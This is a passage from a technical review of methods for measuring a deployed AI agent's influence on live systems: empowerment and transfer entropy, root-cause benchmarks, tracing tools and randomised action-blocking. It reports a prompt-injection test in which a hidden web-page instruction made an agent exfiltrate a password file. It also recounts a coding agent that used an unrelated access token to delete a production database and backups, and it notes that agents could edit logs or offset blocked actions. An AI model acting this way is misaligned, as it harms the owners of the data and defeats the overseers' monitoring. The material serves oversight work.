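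Mutual information also does not depend on which outcome each action produces. Swapping an autoscaler's commands for adding and removing servers would leave its empowerment unchanged. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) raise this problem for a related measure in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. An AI assistant that maximised that measure would value a working interface no more than one rewired so that every goal leads to the wrong result.

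### Estimating empowerment from agents' text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA for agents that read and write text. It estimates what they call effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=E_{s_t}\big[I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)\big]$$

Here $s_*$ is a state a random number of steps in the future. The formula takes no maximum and uses the actions the agent actually chose, so it is closer to transfer entropy than to empowerment in the usual sense. It has the same upper limit as transfer entropy.

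EELMA first uses a language model to turn each observation and action into a short list of numbers. Two small networks then learn to pick out the true future observation from a set that includes futures from other runs, once from the current observation alone and once from both the observation and the action. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two text games (a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle) where they could also calculate the quantity it estimates by counting transitions. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the counted values was 0.80 to 0.94. When a language model reworded the observations, so that the same state appeared in many forms, counting produced typical errors of 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 bits in the puzzle, while EELMA's were 0.05 and 0.13 bits. This is a practical advantage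 because the same state also appears in many forms in a deployed agent's logs.

In both games, the estimate was much lower for moves that the rules rejected than for valid ones. This is the study's most direct evidence that the estimate tracks the effects of actions, because a rejected move changes nothing.

Hidden goals could still mislead the estimator, because it receives only observations and actions, not the agent's task. Suppose two agents start on the same web page, one looking for a printer and the other for a refund form. The first scrolls down and the second hovers over a menu. Neither action changes anything on the server, but each reveals the agent's goal, which also determines its later actions and the page it ends up on. Each agent's first action would carry information about the final page without having influenced it.

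### Results on websites and customer-service tasks

Song and colleagues mainly tested whether empowerment predicts how well agents perform. They ran four models from OpenAI and Alibaba on WebArena, a set of test websites, and compared estimated empowerment with reward, which was discounted for slow completion. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four kinds of site, but there was no clear relation on the shopping site. Across all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. That is better than the simpler measures they tried, such as the variety of pages visited, but with so few points it could be due to chance.

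One exception that matters to operators is Alibaba's Qwen model, which had high empowerment on the Reddit task but did badly because it left the test site for outside pages, mostly the real Reddit, in about 40% of its runs. Its actions affected what it saw next, but not in a way that helped with the task.

In a simulated customer-service test, larger models had higher empowerment on airline tasks, rising from 0.59 to 0.74 bits, but lower empowerment on retail tasks. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands, and each produced a different error message. Those messages count as future observations, so they raised the estimate. To find out whether an agent changes a shop's records, an analyst would have to use the records as the system series rather than the text the agent receives.

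In another test, an agent had to find a username and password and log in before it could use a shop's administration pages. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09 bits. The difference makes sense, because a successful login opens many new pages. But mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure is off by at least 0.09 bits, and an error of that size would hide a small effect. This link would also have been easy to find without EELMA, by comparing the pages that agents reached after valid and invalid passwords.

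### Transfer entropy between robots and people

Transfer entropy has been used in robotics for longer than in work on language models. *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks* used it to map influences between sensors, simulated neurons and motors in three robotic systems. Information flow appeared only at short delays and came from specific parts of the visual input. Flow from what a robot sees to how it moves describes its policy, but the operator is asking about flow in the opposite direction, from the agent's actions to the system.

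Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, looked for robot movements that make a person step closer or move away. A human operator drove the robot, a wheeled base with a tablet for video calls, so the study did not test an AI agent. Six people took part in eight conversations, which produced about 15 minutes of data at ten readings per second.

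Jiang and colleagues used a small neural network to predict the next distance between robot and person from the last two seconds of distances and robot velocities. They then repeated the prediction without the velocities from 0.5 to 2 seconds earlier. The increase in the prediction's uncertainty is the transfer entropy at that moment. Driving towards someone shortens the distance even if the person stands still, so they kept the last half-second of velocities in both predictions to account for the robot's own movement.

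Transfer entropy peaked at the end of forward movements, after which people stepped back, and at the start of backward movements, when people followed at once. Turning on the spot seemed to have little influence. This pattern is plausible and matches the reactions Jiang and colleagues describe from the conversations.

The statistical support is weak, however. Jiang and colleagues selected positive peaks from a smoothed curve and report no surrogate test. Random fluctuations also produce such peaks. By contrast, *Behavioral Teleporting of Individual Ethograms onto Inanimate Robots*, a study of zebrafish and robotic replicas, compared its transfer entropies with 20,000 surrogate values. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the operator could also see the person and may have reacted to small movements before the person stepped back.

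Jiang and colleagues also made no comparison with correlation. A link in which people retreat when the robot advances and follow when it retreats has a consistent direction, so a regression on past velocities might have detected it. They suggest vector autoregression, the kind of model used in Granger's test, for future work.

### Transfer entropy for text

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, apply the same idea to conversations. A language model calculates how probable one speaker's next message is, first with the whole conversation available and then with the other speaker's recent messages blocked. For a source Y, a target X and any other participants Z, semantic transfer entropy is the average gain in log-probability:

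$$STE_{Y\to X}=E\big[\log_2 p(X\mid X^-,Y^-,Z^-)-\log_2 p(X\mid X^-,Z^-)\big]$$

The minus signs mark earlier messages, and Goodall and colleagues divide the result by the number of tokens in the message.

| Conversations | Source → target | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 synthetic dialogues | Flexible speaker → other | 0.52 |
| | Rigid speaker → other | 0.46 |
| 300 appeals for a donation | Persuader → listener | 1.70 |
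| | Listener → persuader | 0.05 |
| 133 counselling sessions | Therapist → client, low quality | 1.62 |
| | Therapist → client, high quality | 0.76 |

The researchers controlled a speaker's style only in the synthetic dialogues. But a single model, GPT-5-nano, wrote both sides of each dialogue in one go, so neither speaker really acted on the other. The difference was also small compared with the variation between dialogues.

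The persuasion result is much larger and appeared in 98% of the conversations. But persuaders ask most of the questions, and a reply such as "yes, I have heard of them" is easy to predict from the question. The measure therefore shows who sets the topic, which may have little to do with who persuades whom. Personal stories were associated with lower values, but Goodall and colleagues warn that this doesn't make them less persuasive. In the counselling sessions, a therapist may steer more because a client says little. That would be the same kind of feedback that makes other logs hard to interpret.

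Blocking part of a conversation may make the predictions worse because language models don't normally read text with such gaps. Goodall and colleagues found that blocking a text and deleting it are not interchangeable. They also state that a causal interpretation requires a stable process, no hidden common causes and an accurate language model. Conversations often change topic, and the previous section showed, using learning agents, that drift can easily produce false links.

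### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests the case in the title question, where an agent has a real effect on a live system but correlation does not show it. A test would need independent proof of the effect, and would have to apply correlation and the information-flow measure to the same log with the same choice of lags and the same false-alarm rate.

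## Evidence from software in operation

No published study appears to apply transfer entropy or Liang's flow to a deployed AI agent's action log. But engineers who run live services have to work out what caused a change, and their methods give some idea of how well lagged measures would work.

### What dashboards compute

Monitoring dashboards also compare metrics across time shifts. Dynatrace's *Causal correlation analysis* describes how an engineer marks a spike on a chart and the software gathers candidate metrics using its map of component dependencies. The software correlates each candidate with the marked series, both raw and smoothed, at the same time step and at shifts of one and two steps in either direction. It slightly lowers the scores of shifted and smoothed versions, then shows the engineer only the candidates that still score at least 0.75.

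This is a lagged correlation, but it doesn't show direction, because a metric that moves after the spike scores as well as one that moves before it. With one-minute readings, the search covers only two minutes either way, so it can miss slower effects. It can also return chance matches: Dynatrace requires enough readings to keep the probability that an unrelated series appears below 0.1%, but with the 5,000 candidates in its example, that still allows up to five on average.

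An agent's actions would have low correlations in such a search. Suppose an agent changes a setting once, halfway through a 30-minute window, and the response time jumps a minute later and stays high. The action series is 1 in one minute and 0 in the other 29, so its correlation with the response time is only about 0.19, even when the series is shifted by the one-minute delay. The heaviest smoothing raises the correlation to about 0.3.

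Other products use the word "correlation" for a before-and-after comparison. Netdata's *Metric Correlations* describes a tool that compares a marked period with a baseline immediately before it that is four times as long. The tool runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on every metric. This test measures how far apart two distributions are, so a metric can rank high because it became more erratic, even if its average stayed the same. For sparse metrics, Netdata recommends a simpler comparison of averages. Datadog's *Metric Correlations* describes a search for metrics that behaved irregularly at about the same time. Such comparisons find which metrics changed, and nearly all metrics change during a surge of traffic.

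Some research tools do use Granger's test. *KPIRoot+* (2025), a method for large cloud systems, tests whether the metrics of individual virtual machines help predict an alarm metric for the whole cluster. It then ranks the machines by a weighted sum of the test result and a similarity score, so a machine whose metric only resembles the alarm metric can outrank one whose metric helps predict it.

### Locating faults whose cause is known

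Many cloud applications consist of dozens of small programs called microservices. To test methods for finding the source of a failure, researchers inject a fault into one service and ask each method to rank all the services. Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, compared 21 such methods. On three demonstration applications (two shops and a ticket-booking site), they overloaded processors, leaked memory, strained disks, delayed network traffic and dropped packets. The score is

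$$\text{Avg@5}=\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\text{AC@}k$$

where AC@k is the share of failures in which the faulty service is among the top $k$. The table averages the published scores over the five kinds of fault.

| Method | Online Boutique | Sock Shop | Train Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Granger graph with PageRank | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Granger graph with random walk | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
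| RUN (neural Granger test) | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| MicroCause (PCMCI) | 0.43 | 0.38 | – |
| NSigma, exact fault time | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| NSigma, fault time 60 seconds late | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| BARO, exact fault time | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BARO, fault time 60 seconds late | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The Granger methods did little better than chance, while two simple before-and-after tests, NSigma and BARO, did very well. NSigma ranks metrics by how many standard deviations they moved after the fault. BARO does much the same with medians and interquartile ranges, which makes it less sensitive to noise. NSigma depends on knowing exactly when the fault began, which is a serious weakness when nobody does. This matters less when the suspected cause is an agent whose log records the time of every action, provided that the effect comes quickly.

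The low scores are weaker evidence against Granger's test than they seem, because the Granger methods first build a graph of links between all the metrics, then use a separate algorithm to pick the cause of the fault from the graph. Three very different ways of building the graph, each followed by a random walk, got identical scores for every fault in Sock Shop, so the walk probably determined the result. Building the graph is also much harder than testing one link, which is the problem an operator has when checking whether one agent affects one response time. In simulations, Granger's test scored 0.46 out of 1 for recovering a graph of 10 metrics and 0.18 for one of 50, and PCMCI scored 0.12 and 0.04.

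The injected faults also favour the simple tests because they cause large, lasting shifts, whereas Granger's test relies on repeated small movements in one series that precede movements in another. None of the 21 methods used transfer entropy or Liang's flow, so it is unknown how those two measures would perform on these data.

Some of the same researchers later released a larger public benchmark, *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 735 failures of 11 kinds, including five kinds of programming error, from the same three applications. Two audits from 2026 show that scores on it need careful interpretation.

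Buljić (2026), in *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, examined the 375 failures for which RCAEval has only metrics. These failures came from faults injected into only five services per application. A ranker that used only a record of which services had been faulty in its training examples, and no measurements, scored 0.488, compared with 0.137 for random choice.

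| Method | Familiar applications | Application absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| No measurements, only past culprits | 0.488 | 0.192 |
| Service whose metrics deviate most | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| Neural network without a graph | 0.864 | 0.671 |
| Neural network with a graph | 0.867 | 0.613 |

The graph of connections between services added nothing reliable. On an unfamiliar application, the simple deviation rule beat both networks.

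Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran 16 methods on three benchmarks, including RCAEval and PetShop. On PetShop, a basic correlation ranking put the true cause first in 63.9% of cases, averaged over four traffic scenarios, compared with 44.5% for the best published method. PetShop has only 68 cases, and the difference between these two methods could be due to chance, but the correlation ranking's lead over the other four published methods was statistically significant.

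Simple methods can also fail badly. BARO ranked the faulty service first in 84.8% of the original Sock Shop failures, but in only 6.7% of a second set from the same application. The second set included disk activity, and BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 81 of 90 cases, whatever the fault. A before-and-after test like BARO ranks metrics by how much they change, and some metrics change a lot whenever anything goes wrong. The faulty service was usually still among BARO's top three.

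### Following an action to what it touched

An operator who can record the path from an action to its effect may not need statistics. An action log lists the agent's commands, and a request trace carries an identifier from one service to the next. A system-call record lists each program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reads the messages between an agent and its language model, and records the system calls of the agent and of every process it starts. The software links a reply from the model to later system calls if they come from the agent's family of processes, contain the same file names or commands, or follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds. In one test, a web page with a hidden instruction led an agent to send a password file to an outside server, and the software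 reconstructed the whole chain of events. Running the software slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

Zheng and colleagues report case studies but not how often the links are wrong. The time window is a crude lagged measure, and it can fail when several agents work at once. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, warn that joining records by time can attribute one agent's actions to another. Their software connects a command to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits, and it marks the connection as inferred and non-causal. In their tests, it correctly made no connection when two processes fit. But when the record was incomplete, a single remaining candidate could look like a unique match. Their portable version, which samples running processes at intervals, made three test workloads take 62% to 409% longer.

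Delays are a further problem. An agent can write a scheduled task that the operating system runs an hour after the agent has stopped. The process that runs the task doesn't descend from the agent, and a half-second window won't connect the two. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each exchange with the model and passes the label to the processes, files and network connections that the exchange leads to. When the scheduler opens the task's file an hour later, the scheduler picks up the label. This worked in two case studies and slowed the agent by at most 8%. However, labels can spread so widely that they stop being informative, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often a label is wrong or missing.

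A log is also less reliable if the agent can edit it, as an agent with broad permissions might be able to do. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that the descriptions of the systems it reviewed established no guarantee against tampering.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Gizmochina reports that the agent ran into mismatched credentials in a test environment, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a command that deleted a storage volume. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the hosting company, Railway, let that one command delete the backups too, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

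The call ties the agent to the loss, because the agent sent one destructive command and the data were gone within seconds. Correlation and transfer entropy would have been useless, because both need many repetitions and the agent sent the command only once.

The agent's own explanation is a different kind of evidence. The founder, Jer Crane, writing as lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, said that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent also admitted guessing and skipping basic checks. Such an explanation may be a useful lead, but it isn't a record of what happened, because a language model writes it after the event and could write an equally fluent confession to something it had not done.

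The call also doesn't determine how to divide the blame. Crane faulted the companies behind both products. The same command would have done far less harm if the backups had been out of its reach, but a log can't show that because it records only what happened.

### Effects that leave no trail

The same limit applies to ordinary actions. A trace can show that an autoscaler started a server at 9:04 and that the server then handled 3,000 requests, but not what the response time would have been without the server. To estimate that, the operator would need to compare it with other times or run an experiment.

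Some effects don't pass through anything a trace follows. If an agent runs a large database query, other customers' requests may slow down because they compete for the same disk. Those requests exchange no data with the agent, so no label reaches them. An agent may also make hundreds of small changes whose combined effect is visible only in a daily average. Even complete traces of each change would not show that total effect.

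Traces can still improve the statistics by supplying exact times and narrowing the list of possible causes. They also show what the agent read before it acted, which can reveal a confounder. The operator has to use that information carefully, however, because conditioning on everything a rule-following agent observed reduces the agent's measured influence to zero.

### Rare actions and event sequences

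Transfer entropy and Liang's flow take one value per time step, but many agents act only a few times a day. With readings every 15 seconds, an agent that acts ten times a day leaves 5,750 of the 5,760 steps without an action. Transfer entropy from one past step of the action record then cannot exceed about 0.018 bits, however strong the effect. If the ten actions are all of different kinds, the log has only one example of each.

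Methods for event sequences drop the empty steps and treat the log as an ordered list, such as "agent restarted the cache" followed by "response time passed 500 ms". A common model is the Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. It has a parameter for every ordered pair of event types, so 1,000 types require a million parameters. Most pairs also rarely occur together. In a collection of vehicle fault logs with 29,100 event types and about 150 events per log, a given pair would appear together in about one in 38,000 logs if all types were equally common.

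Math (2026), in *SEQ2CAUSE*, avoids counting pairs by training a network to predict the next event, as a language model predicts the next word. The method, seq2cause, then measures how much a past event changes the forecast of a later one, using the conditional mutual information $I(C;Y\mid Z)$. Here $C$ is whether the suspected cause occurs at a given position in the list, $Y$ is whether the effect comes next, and $Z$ is everything before that position. This is the same kind of quantity as transfer entropy, conditioned on the whole history. For longer lags, the method replaces the events in between with random ones, so that only a direct link can still change the forecast. This randomisation takes place inside the trained model, not in the real system, so the result depends on the model and on further assumptions.

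The most demanding assumption is that there are no hidden confounders. An agent that adds servers before the morning rush would still appear to cause the slowdown that follows if the log didn't record traffic.

Math first tested seq2cause on simulated sequences with 1,000 event types. The score, F1, is 100% if a method finds every real link and reports no false ones. On single sequences, seq2cause scored 91% and a neural version of Granger's test scored 69%. Both used the same kind of trained predictor, so most of the difference probably comes from the test applied to it. When Math pooled 50,000 sequences to find general rules, seq2cause scored 65% and the better of two simple co-occurrence measures scored 29%. The Hawkes method did not finish in the time allowed.

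The task on the vehicle logs was to find which fault codes led to which failures. The method scored 46% on single logs and 57% on pooled logs, compared with 26% for a co-occurrence score on the pooled logs. These figures measure agreement with experts, whose labels of the true causes were incomplete in some cases.

Math also proves a limit on the error of the estimated information. A new calculation puts the worst-case limit at about 1.1 nats for the simulations' model error of 0.05. A yes-or-no event has at most 0.69 nats of entropy, so this limit rules out no possible error. Math relies on a tighter limit that counts only the part of the error relevant to one event, but that part would have to be about two trillionths of a nat for the limit to match the cut-off for reporting a link, 0.00003 nats. The support for the method therefore comes from its test results.

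Math did not test the method on AI agents. An operator could combine an agent's commands and the monitor's alerts into one list of events, but would need enough data to train the predictor. The vehicle collection had 300,000 logs, far more than a single agent is likely to produce in its first months. An agent that always responded to the same logged events in the same way would score zero, as it does with transfer entropy.

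## Tests that change or randomise the agent's actions

The log of the agent that assigned processor cores could not show whether each core saves 20 ms, has no effect or adds 10 ms. Forcing the agent to assign one extra core at randomly chosen steps would show which is true, because the next reading would on average fall by 20 ms, stay the same or rise by 10 ms.

Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, explains the difference with a message sent over a noisy channel. The sent and decoded messages are statistically dependent, and their joint distribution does not show which came first. Changing the sent message changes the decoded one, but replacing the decoder with a device that always outputs the same text does not change the sent message.

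An experiment isn't always necessary. Suppose the log includes a set of variables $U$ that accounts for every common cause of the action and the next reading, and that the action itself does not affect. Then Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment gives the result of forcing the action:

$$p(s\mid do(a))=\sum_u p(s\mid a,u)\,p(u)$$

In the earlier database bottleneck example, $U$ is traffic, and the formula gives a 50% chance of a slow reading whether or not the agent adds a server, which is the same result as forcing the action. But the formula works only if the agent sometimes acts differently in the same traffic, and an agent with a fixed rule never does.

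### Information flow under intervention

Ay and Polani's measure replaces observed probabilities with those an experimenter would get by setting variables from outside. The information flow from the action $A$ to the next reading $S'$, while the experimenter also sets $Z$, is

$$I(A\to S'\mid do(Z))=\sum_{z,a,s'}p(z)\,p(a\mid do(z))\,p(s'\mid do(a,z))\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid do(a,z))}{\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid do(z))\,p(s'\mid do(a',z))}$$

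Ay and Polani compare this to tracing a river with dye, but they warn that information flows, unlike water flows, are not additive. Injecting a little extra information therefore doesn't directly measure the flow in the undisturbed system.

In one of their examples, put in terms of agents, an agent and a backup controller both copy a random signal, and a system copies the agent. Because the backup always matches the agent, the agent and the system share 0 bits of information once the backup's state is known. But the interventional flow from the agent to the system is 1 bit, because an experimenter can set the backup without changing the agent. If the system instead chose at random whenever the two controllers disagreed, the flow would be only 0.31 bits. The records would be the same in both cases, since the controllers never disagree unless someone intervenes.

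The measure can still miss the effect of an agent that follows a fixed rule. The term $p(a\mid do(z))$ is the agent's own response to $z$, so setting the readings that the rule uses also fixes the action. The flow is then zero. Ay and Polani report 1 bit for the two series that copy each other, which is correct if the experimenter sets only the latest reading. But their formula for that example sets the whole past, which would determine the action and give 0. The experimenter can avoid this problem by also choosing the actions at random.

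### A comparison on cellular automata

Lizier and Prokopenko compared this measure with transfer entropy in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*. They used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. Under the rule they chose, a cell flips if at least one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise stays as it is. The table gives the average influence of a cell on its right-hand neighbour.

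| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, 16 past states of the receiving cell | 0.080 |
| The same, also conditioned on the other neighbour | 0.193 |
| Transfer entropy, 1 past state and the other neighbour | 0.521 |
| Interventional information flow | 0.523 |

A value near 0.5 makes sense because a cell can change the outcome only when the neighbour on the other side is 0, which happens about half the time.

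The low values in the first two rows come largely from a background pattern that repeats every four steps. Each cell depends on its neighbours to continue the cycle, so changing a neighbour would break it. But the cell's own last 16 states are enough to predict the cycle, so transfer entropy is close to zero. Transfer entropy is high only along moving disturbances called gliders, where interventional flow is no higher than in the background. An agent that acts on a fixed schedule resembles the background pattern, so transfer entropy may be low even if its actions change the system.

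Lizier and Prokopenko suggest transfer entropy as a substitute when nobody can intervene, provided that the analyst conditions on all the other direct causes of the next state and nothing else. That is hard to guarantee, because those causes are usually what the analyst is trying to find. The log must also include the combinations of conditions that produce the effect. If a short circuit starts a fire only near flammable material, and the log contains no short circuits near such material, transfer entropy will not link short circuits to fires.

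### Cutting the link

Janzing and colleagues define causal strength by an imagined experiment. They cut the link from the action to the system and feed the system an independent copy of the action, drawn at random with the agent's usual frequencies. The strength is the relative entropy between the joint distributions before and after the cut, which is an average of the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\mathfrak{C}_{A\to S'}=D(P\,\|\,P_{\text{cut}})=\sum_{a,z,s'}p(a,z,s')\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a,z)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s'\mid a',z)}$$

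Here $z$ stands for the other direct causes of the next reading. In the paper's vaccine example, cutting the link means giving the same number of doses to randomly chosen people, regardless of who asked for them. With an agent, it would mean carrying out the same mix of actions at random times.

In their one-link case, the action copies an earlier reading, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and a later reading copies the action. Transfer entropy is 0 bits because the earlier reading already determines the later one. Cutting the link changes the probabilities as follows:

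| Action, later reading | Link intact | Link cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The two pairs that occur are twice as probable as they would be after the cut, so the strength is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Copying errors change the result only gradually. With 1% errors, the strength is 0.92 bits, while transfer entropy between the two series that copy each other is 0.06 bits.

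Janzing and colleagues also prove that

$$\mathfrak{C}_{A\to S'}=I(A;S'\mid Z)+D\big(P(S'\mid Z)\,\|\,P_{\text{cut}}(S'\mid Z)\big)$$

If $Z$ is the system's past, the first term is transfer entropy with one past action. Transfer entropy omits the second term, which is zero if the action is independent of $Z$. Randomising the actions therefore makes the two measures agree, as long as the system's past includes the other direct causes.

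A new calculation for the agent with the processor cores gives a causal strength of 0.097 nats if each core saves 20 ms, 0 nats if cores have no effect and 0.026 nats if each core adds 10 ms. The log is the same in all three cases, so an analyst can calculate the strength only after finding out what effect the cores have.

Janzing and colleagues object to most other measures. The average causal effect is the change in the average outcome when someone switches the cause from 0 to 1. It is zero when the outcome is the XOR of the cause and a fair coin, and so is the share of variance explained. They also reject mutual information because of confounding, and conditional mutual information because it vanishes when the source copies the variable being conditioned on. Ay and Polani's flow is zero for an XOR if the two inputs are independent and the experimenter sets only one. It is also zero if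 the experimenter sets the second input too and the first copies it.

Janzing and colleagues' own measure can give odd results too. If three agents always vote the same way and a system follows the majority, each agent has a causal strength of 0, because the other two outvote any change, but the three together have a causal strength of 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues don't claim that measures that break their rules are wrong, and they say the choice of measure may depend on the purpose. Their method also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the reading. An operator can ensure this by actually randomising the action.

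### Perturbing an agent or its surroundings

In October 2026, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil published a protocol for testing influence in both directions between an agent and its environment, in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. Their world is a ring of 210 cells, ten of which count as the agent. After 64 updates they flip one cell, run the flipped and unflipped versions for 32 more, and record which cells differ. Flipping a cell in the agent tests the agent's influence on the environment, which is the direction an operator cares about. Flipping a cell in the environment tests the environment's influence on the agent. In a third test, they flip a cell in the agent but make the environment follow the course it took without the flip, to see whether the agent retains the change by itself.

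They tried 2,000 pairs of rules, one for the agent and one for the environment, from 16 starting states each. Their directional score favoured the agent in 725 pairs and the environment in 900, and was zero in 375. The score multiplies the difference between the two directions by the retention result, so it can be zero even when there is a real effect. In one pair, flips in the agent reached the environment, but the score was zero because the agent retained nothing. An operator should therefore look at the agent's effect on the environment separately.

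The direction can also depend on where the experimenter draws the agent's boundary. For one pair of rules, widening the agent from six cells to twenty reversed the direction, although this also changed how many cells followed each rule. With a deployed agent, the experimenter would have to decide whether its notes and scheduled tasks count as part of it.

The same researchers built two controllers that had identical information scores but always took opposite actions. One succeeded at its task 78.8% of the time and the other 21.2%. Like empowerment, a randomised test of information flow therefore doesn't show whether an agent's influence is helpful.

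An earlier method from DeepMind mainly tested the opposite direction, the environment's effect on the agent. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) altered small grid worlds to find out what drove an agent's choices. In one, an agent had learned to fetch a reward from the left or right end of a corridor, and the type of floor during training always matched the side with the reward. When the reward was on the left, the agent went left with probability 0.996. This fell to 0.536 when the researchers moved the reward independently of the floor, because the agent had been following the floor type instead of the reward.

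In another of their tests, two agents step left or right at the same moment, and one usually imitates the other. Observation alone leaves the probability that blue leads at 0.5. Forcing red to step left lowers it to 0.361 if blue also steps left and raises it to 0.823 if blue steps right. One forced move is weak evidence, but by the same figures, if blue matched ten forced moves in a row, the probability that red leads would be 99.7%. This is the closest of their tests to the operator's problem, because it involves changing an action and looking for an effect on something else.

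### Withholding a few actions at random

On a live system, an operator can place a switch between the agent and the system that randomly blocks a small share of the low-risk actions the agent proposes. The operator can then measure the effect of carrying out these actions by comparing what follows the blocked ones with what follows the low-risk ones allowed through. The agent's reasons for acting don't confound the comparison, because they differ between the two groups only by chance.

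Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, worked out the statistics for experiments on a single system over time. Their data came from AHL Partners, a hedge fund that had randomly assigned trading orders to people or to algorithms. For an effect within one step, their estimate at step $t$ is

$$\hat\tau_t=\frac{W_t\,Y_t}{p_t}-\frac{(1-W_t)\,Y_t}{1-p_t}$$

where $W_t$ is 1 if the action went ahead and 0 if not, $Y_t$ is the outcome, and $p_t$ is the probability of going ahead. The average over many steps is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. The probability may depend on anything already observed, but it must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the operator has to log it at the time.

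An invented example shows why the log must include the probabilities. An agent makes 500 proposals at night, when the response time is 400 ms, and 500 by day, when it is 600 ms. Its actions have no effect on the response time. The operator blocks 10% of the proposals at night and, more cautiously, 2% by day.

| | Blocked | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Night (400 ms) | 50 | 450 |
| Day (600 ms) | 10 | 490 |
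| Plain average | 433 ms | 504 ms |
| Weighted average | 500 ms | 500 ms |

Based on the plain averages, the actions appear to slow the site by 71 ms. Dividing each count by its probability brings every cell to 500 proposals, and the difference disappears.

A language model can word the same action in many ways, so the probability that it chooses a given action is hard to calculate. A separate switch that blocks actions at random has a known probability, because the experimenter sets it. The switch should block actions without returning an error, or the agent may try again.

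Bojinov and Shephard's randomisation test requires no assumptions about the distribution of the readings. If the actions had no effect at any time, the readings would have been the same under any other sequence of blocks. The operator redraws the blocks many times with the logged probabilities, recomputes the difference each time, and counts how often the recomputed difference is at least as large as the observed one.

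The test can use any statistic in place of the difference in averages, including transfer entropy from the switch to the readings. The redrawn blocks then replace the shuffled data of an ordinary surrogate test. Drift no longer produces false links, because the switch blocked actions at random. Transfer entropy would be a sensible choice for the agent that flips a setting.

### How many decisions are enough

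Suppose the operator blocks 5% of actions and wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the 5% significance level. With independent outcomes, the number of decisions needed is

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.2^2\times0.05\times0.95}\approx4{,}100$$

The test would need about 4,000 decisions, of which about 200 would be blocked. This would take about 17 hours for an agent that makes a decision every 15 seconds, and more than a year for one that acts ten times a day.

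The standard deviation here is that of the outcome minus a forecast made before the decision, as Bojinov and Shephard recommend. Their basic formula uses the raw outcome, so its variance depends on the outcome's square. If response times average 500 ms with a standard deviation of 100 ms, using the raw times would multiply the required number by 26.

This calculation is wrong if an action's effect lasts beyond its own step (carry-over). For example, if the full effect of 0.2 standard deviations builds up evenly over four consecutive actions, blocking one action changes the next reading by only 0.05 standard deviations.

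| Design | Decisions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in one step, 5% blocked | 4,100 | 200 |
| Effect in one step, 50% blocked | 790 | 390 |
| Effect over four steps, only the next reading compared, 5% blocked | 66,000 | 3,300 |
| Effect over four steps, all four parts estimated and added, 5% blocked | 16,500 | 830 |

The last row assumes that the four parts simply add up. Without that assumption, the operator would want to compare runs of blocked actions with runs of completed ones, but among 4,100 decisions, two blocks in a row occur only about ten times, and four in a row almost never.

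Bojinov and Shephard also give an estimate for delayed effects that weights all patterns of later actions equally. By their formula, each extra step of delay multiplies the estimate's variance by 5.3 if the operator blocks 5% of actions, but does not change it if the operator blocks half.

Correlation between successive readings is a smaller problem than carry-over. Bojinov and Shephard prove that the errors of the estimates at different steps are uncorrelated, whatever pattern the readings follow, because the random draws are the only source of error.

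The agent can also hide the effect of a blocked action by making up for it later. If the switch stops the agent from adding one server, and the agent responds to the slower site by adding two at the next step, later readings will barely differ. The experiment then measures the effect of blocking one action while the agent is free to compensate, which may be much smaller than the effect of having no agent.

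### Switching the whole agent on and off

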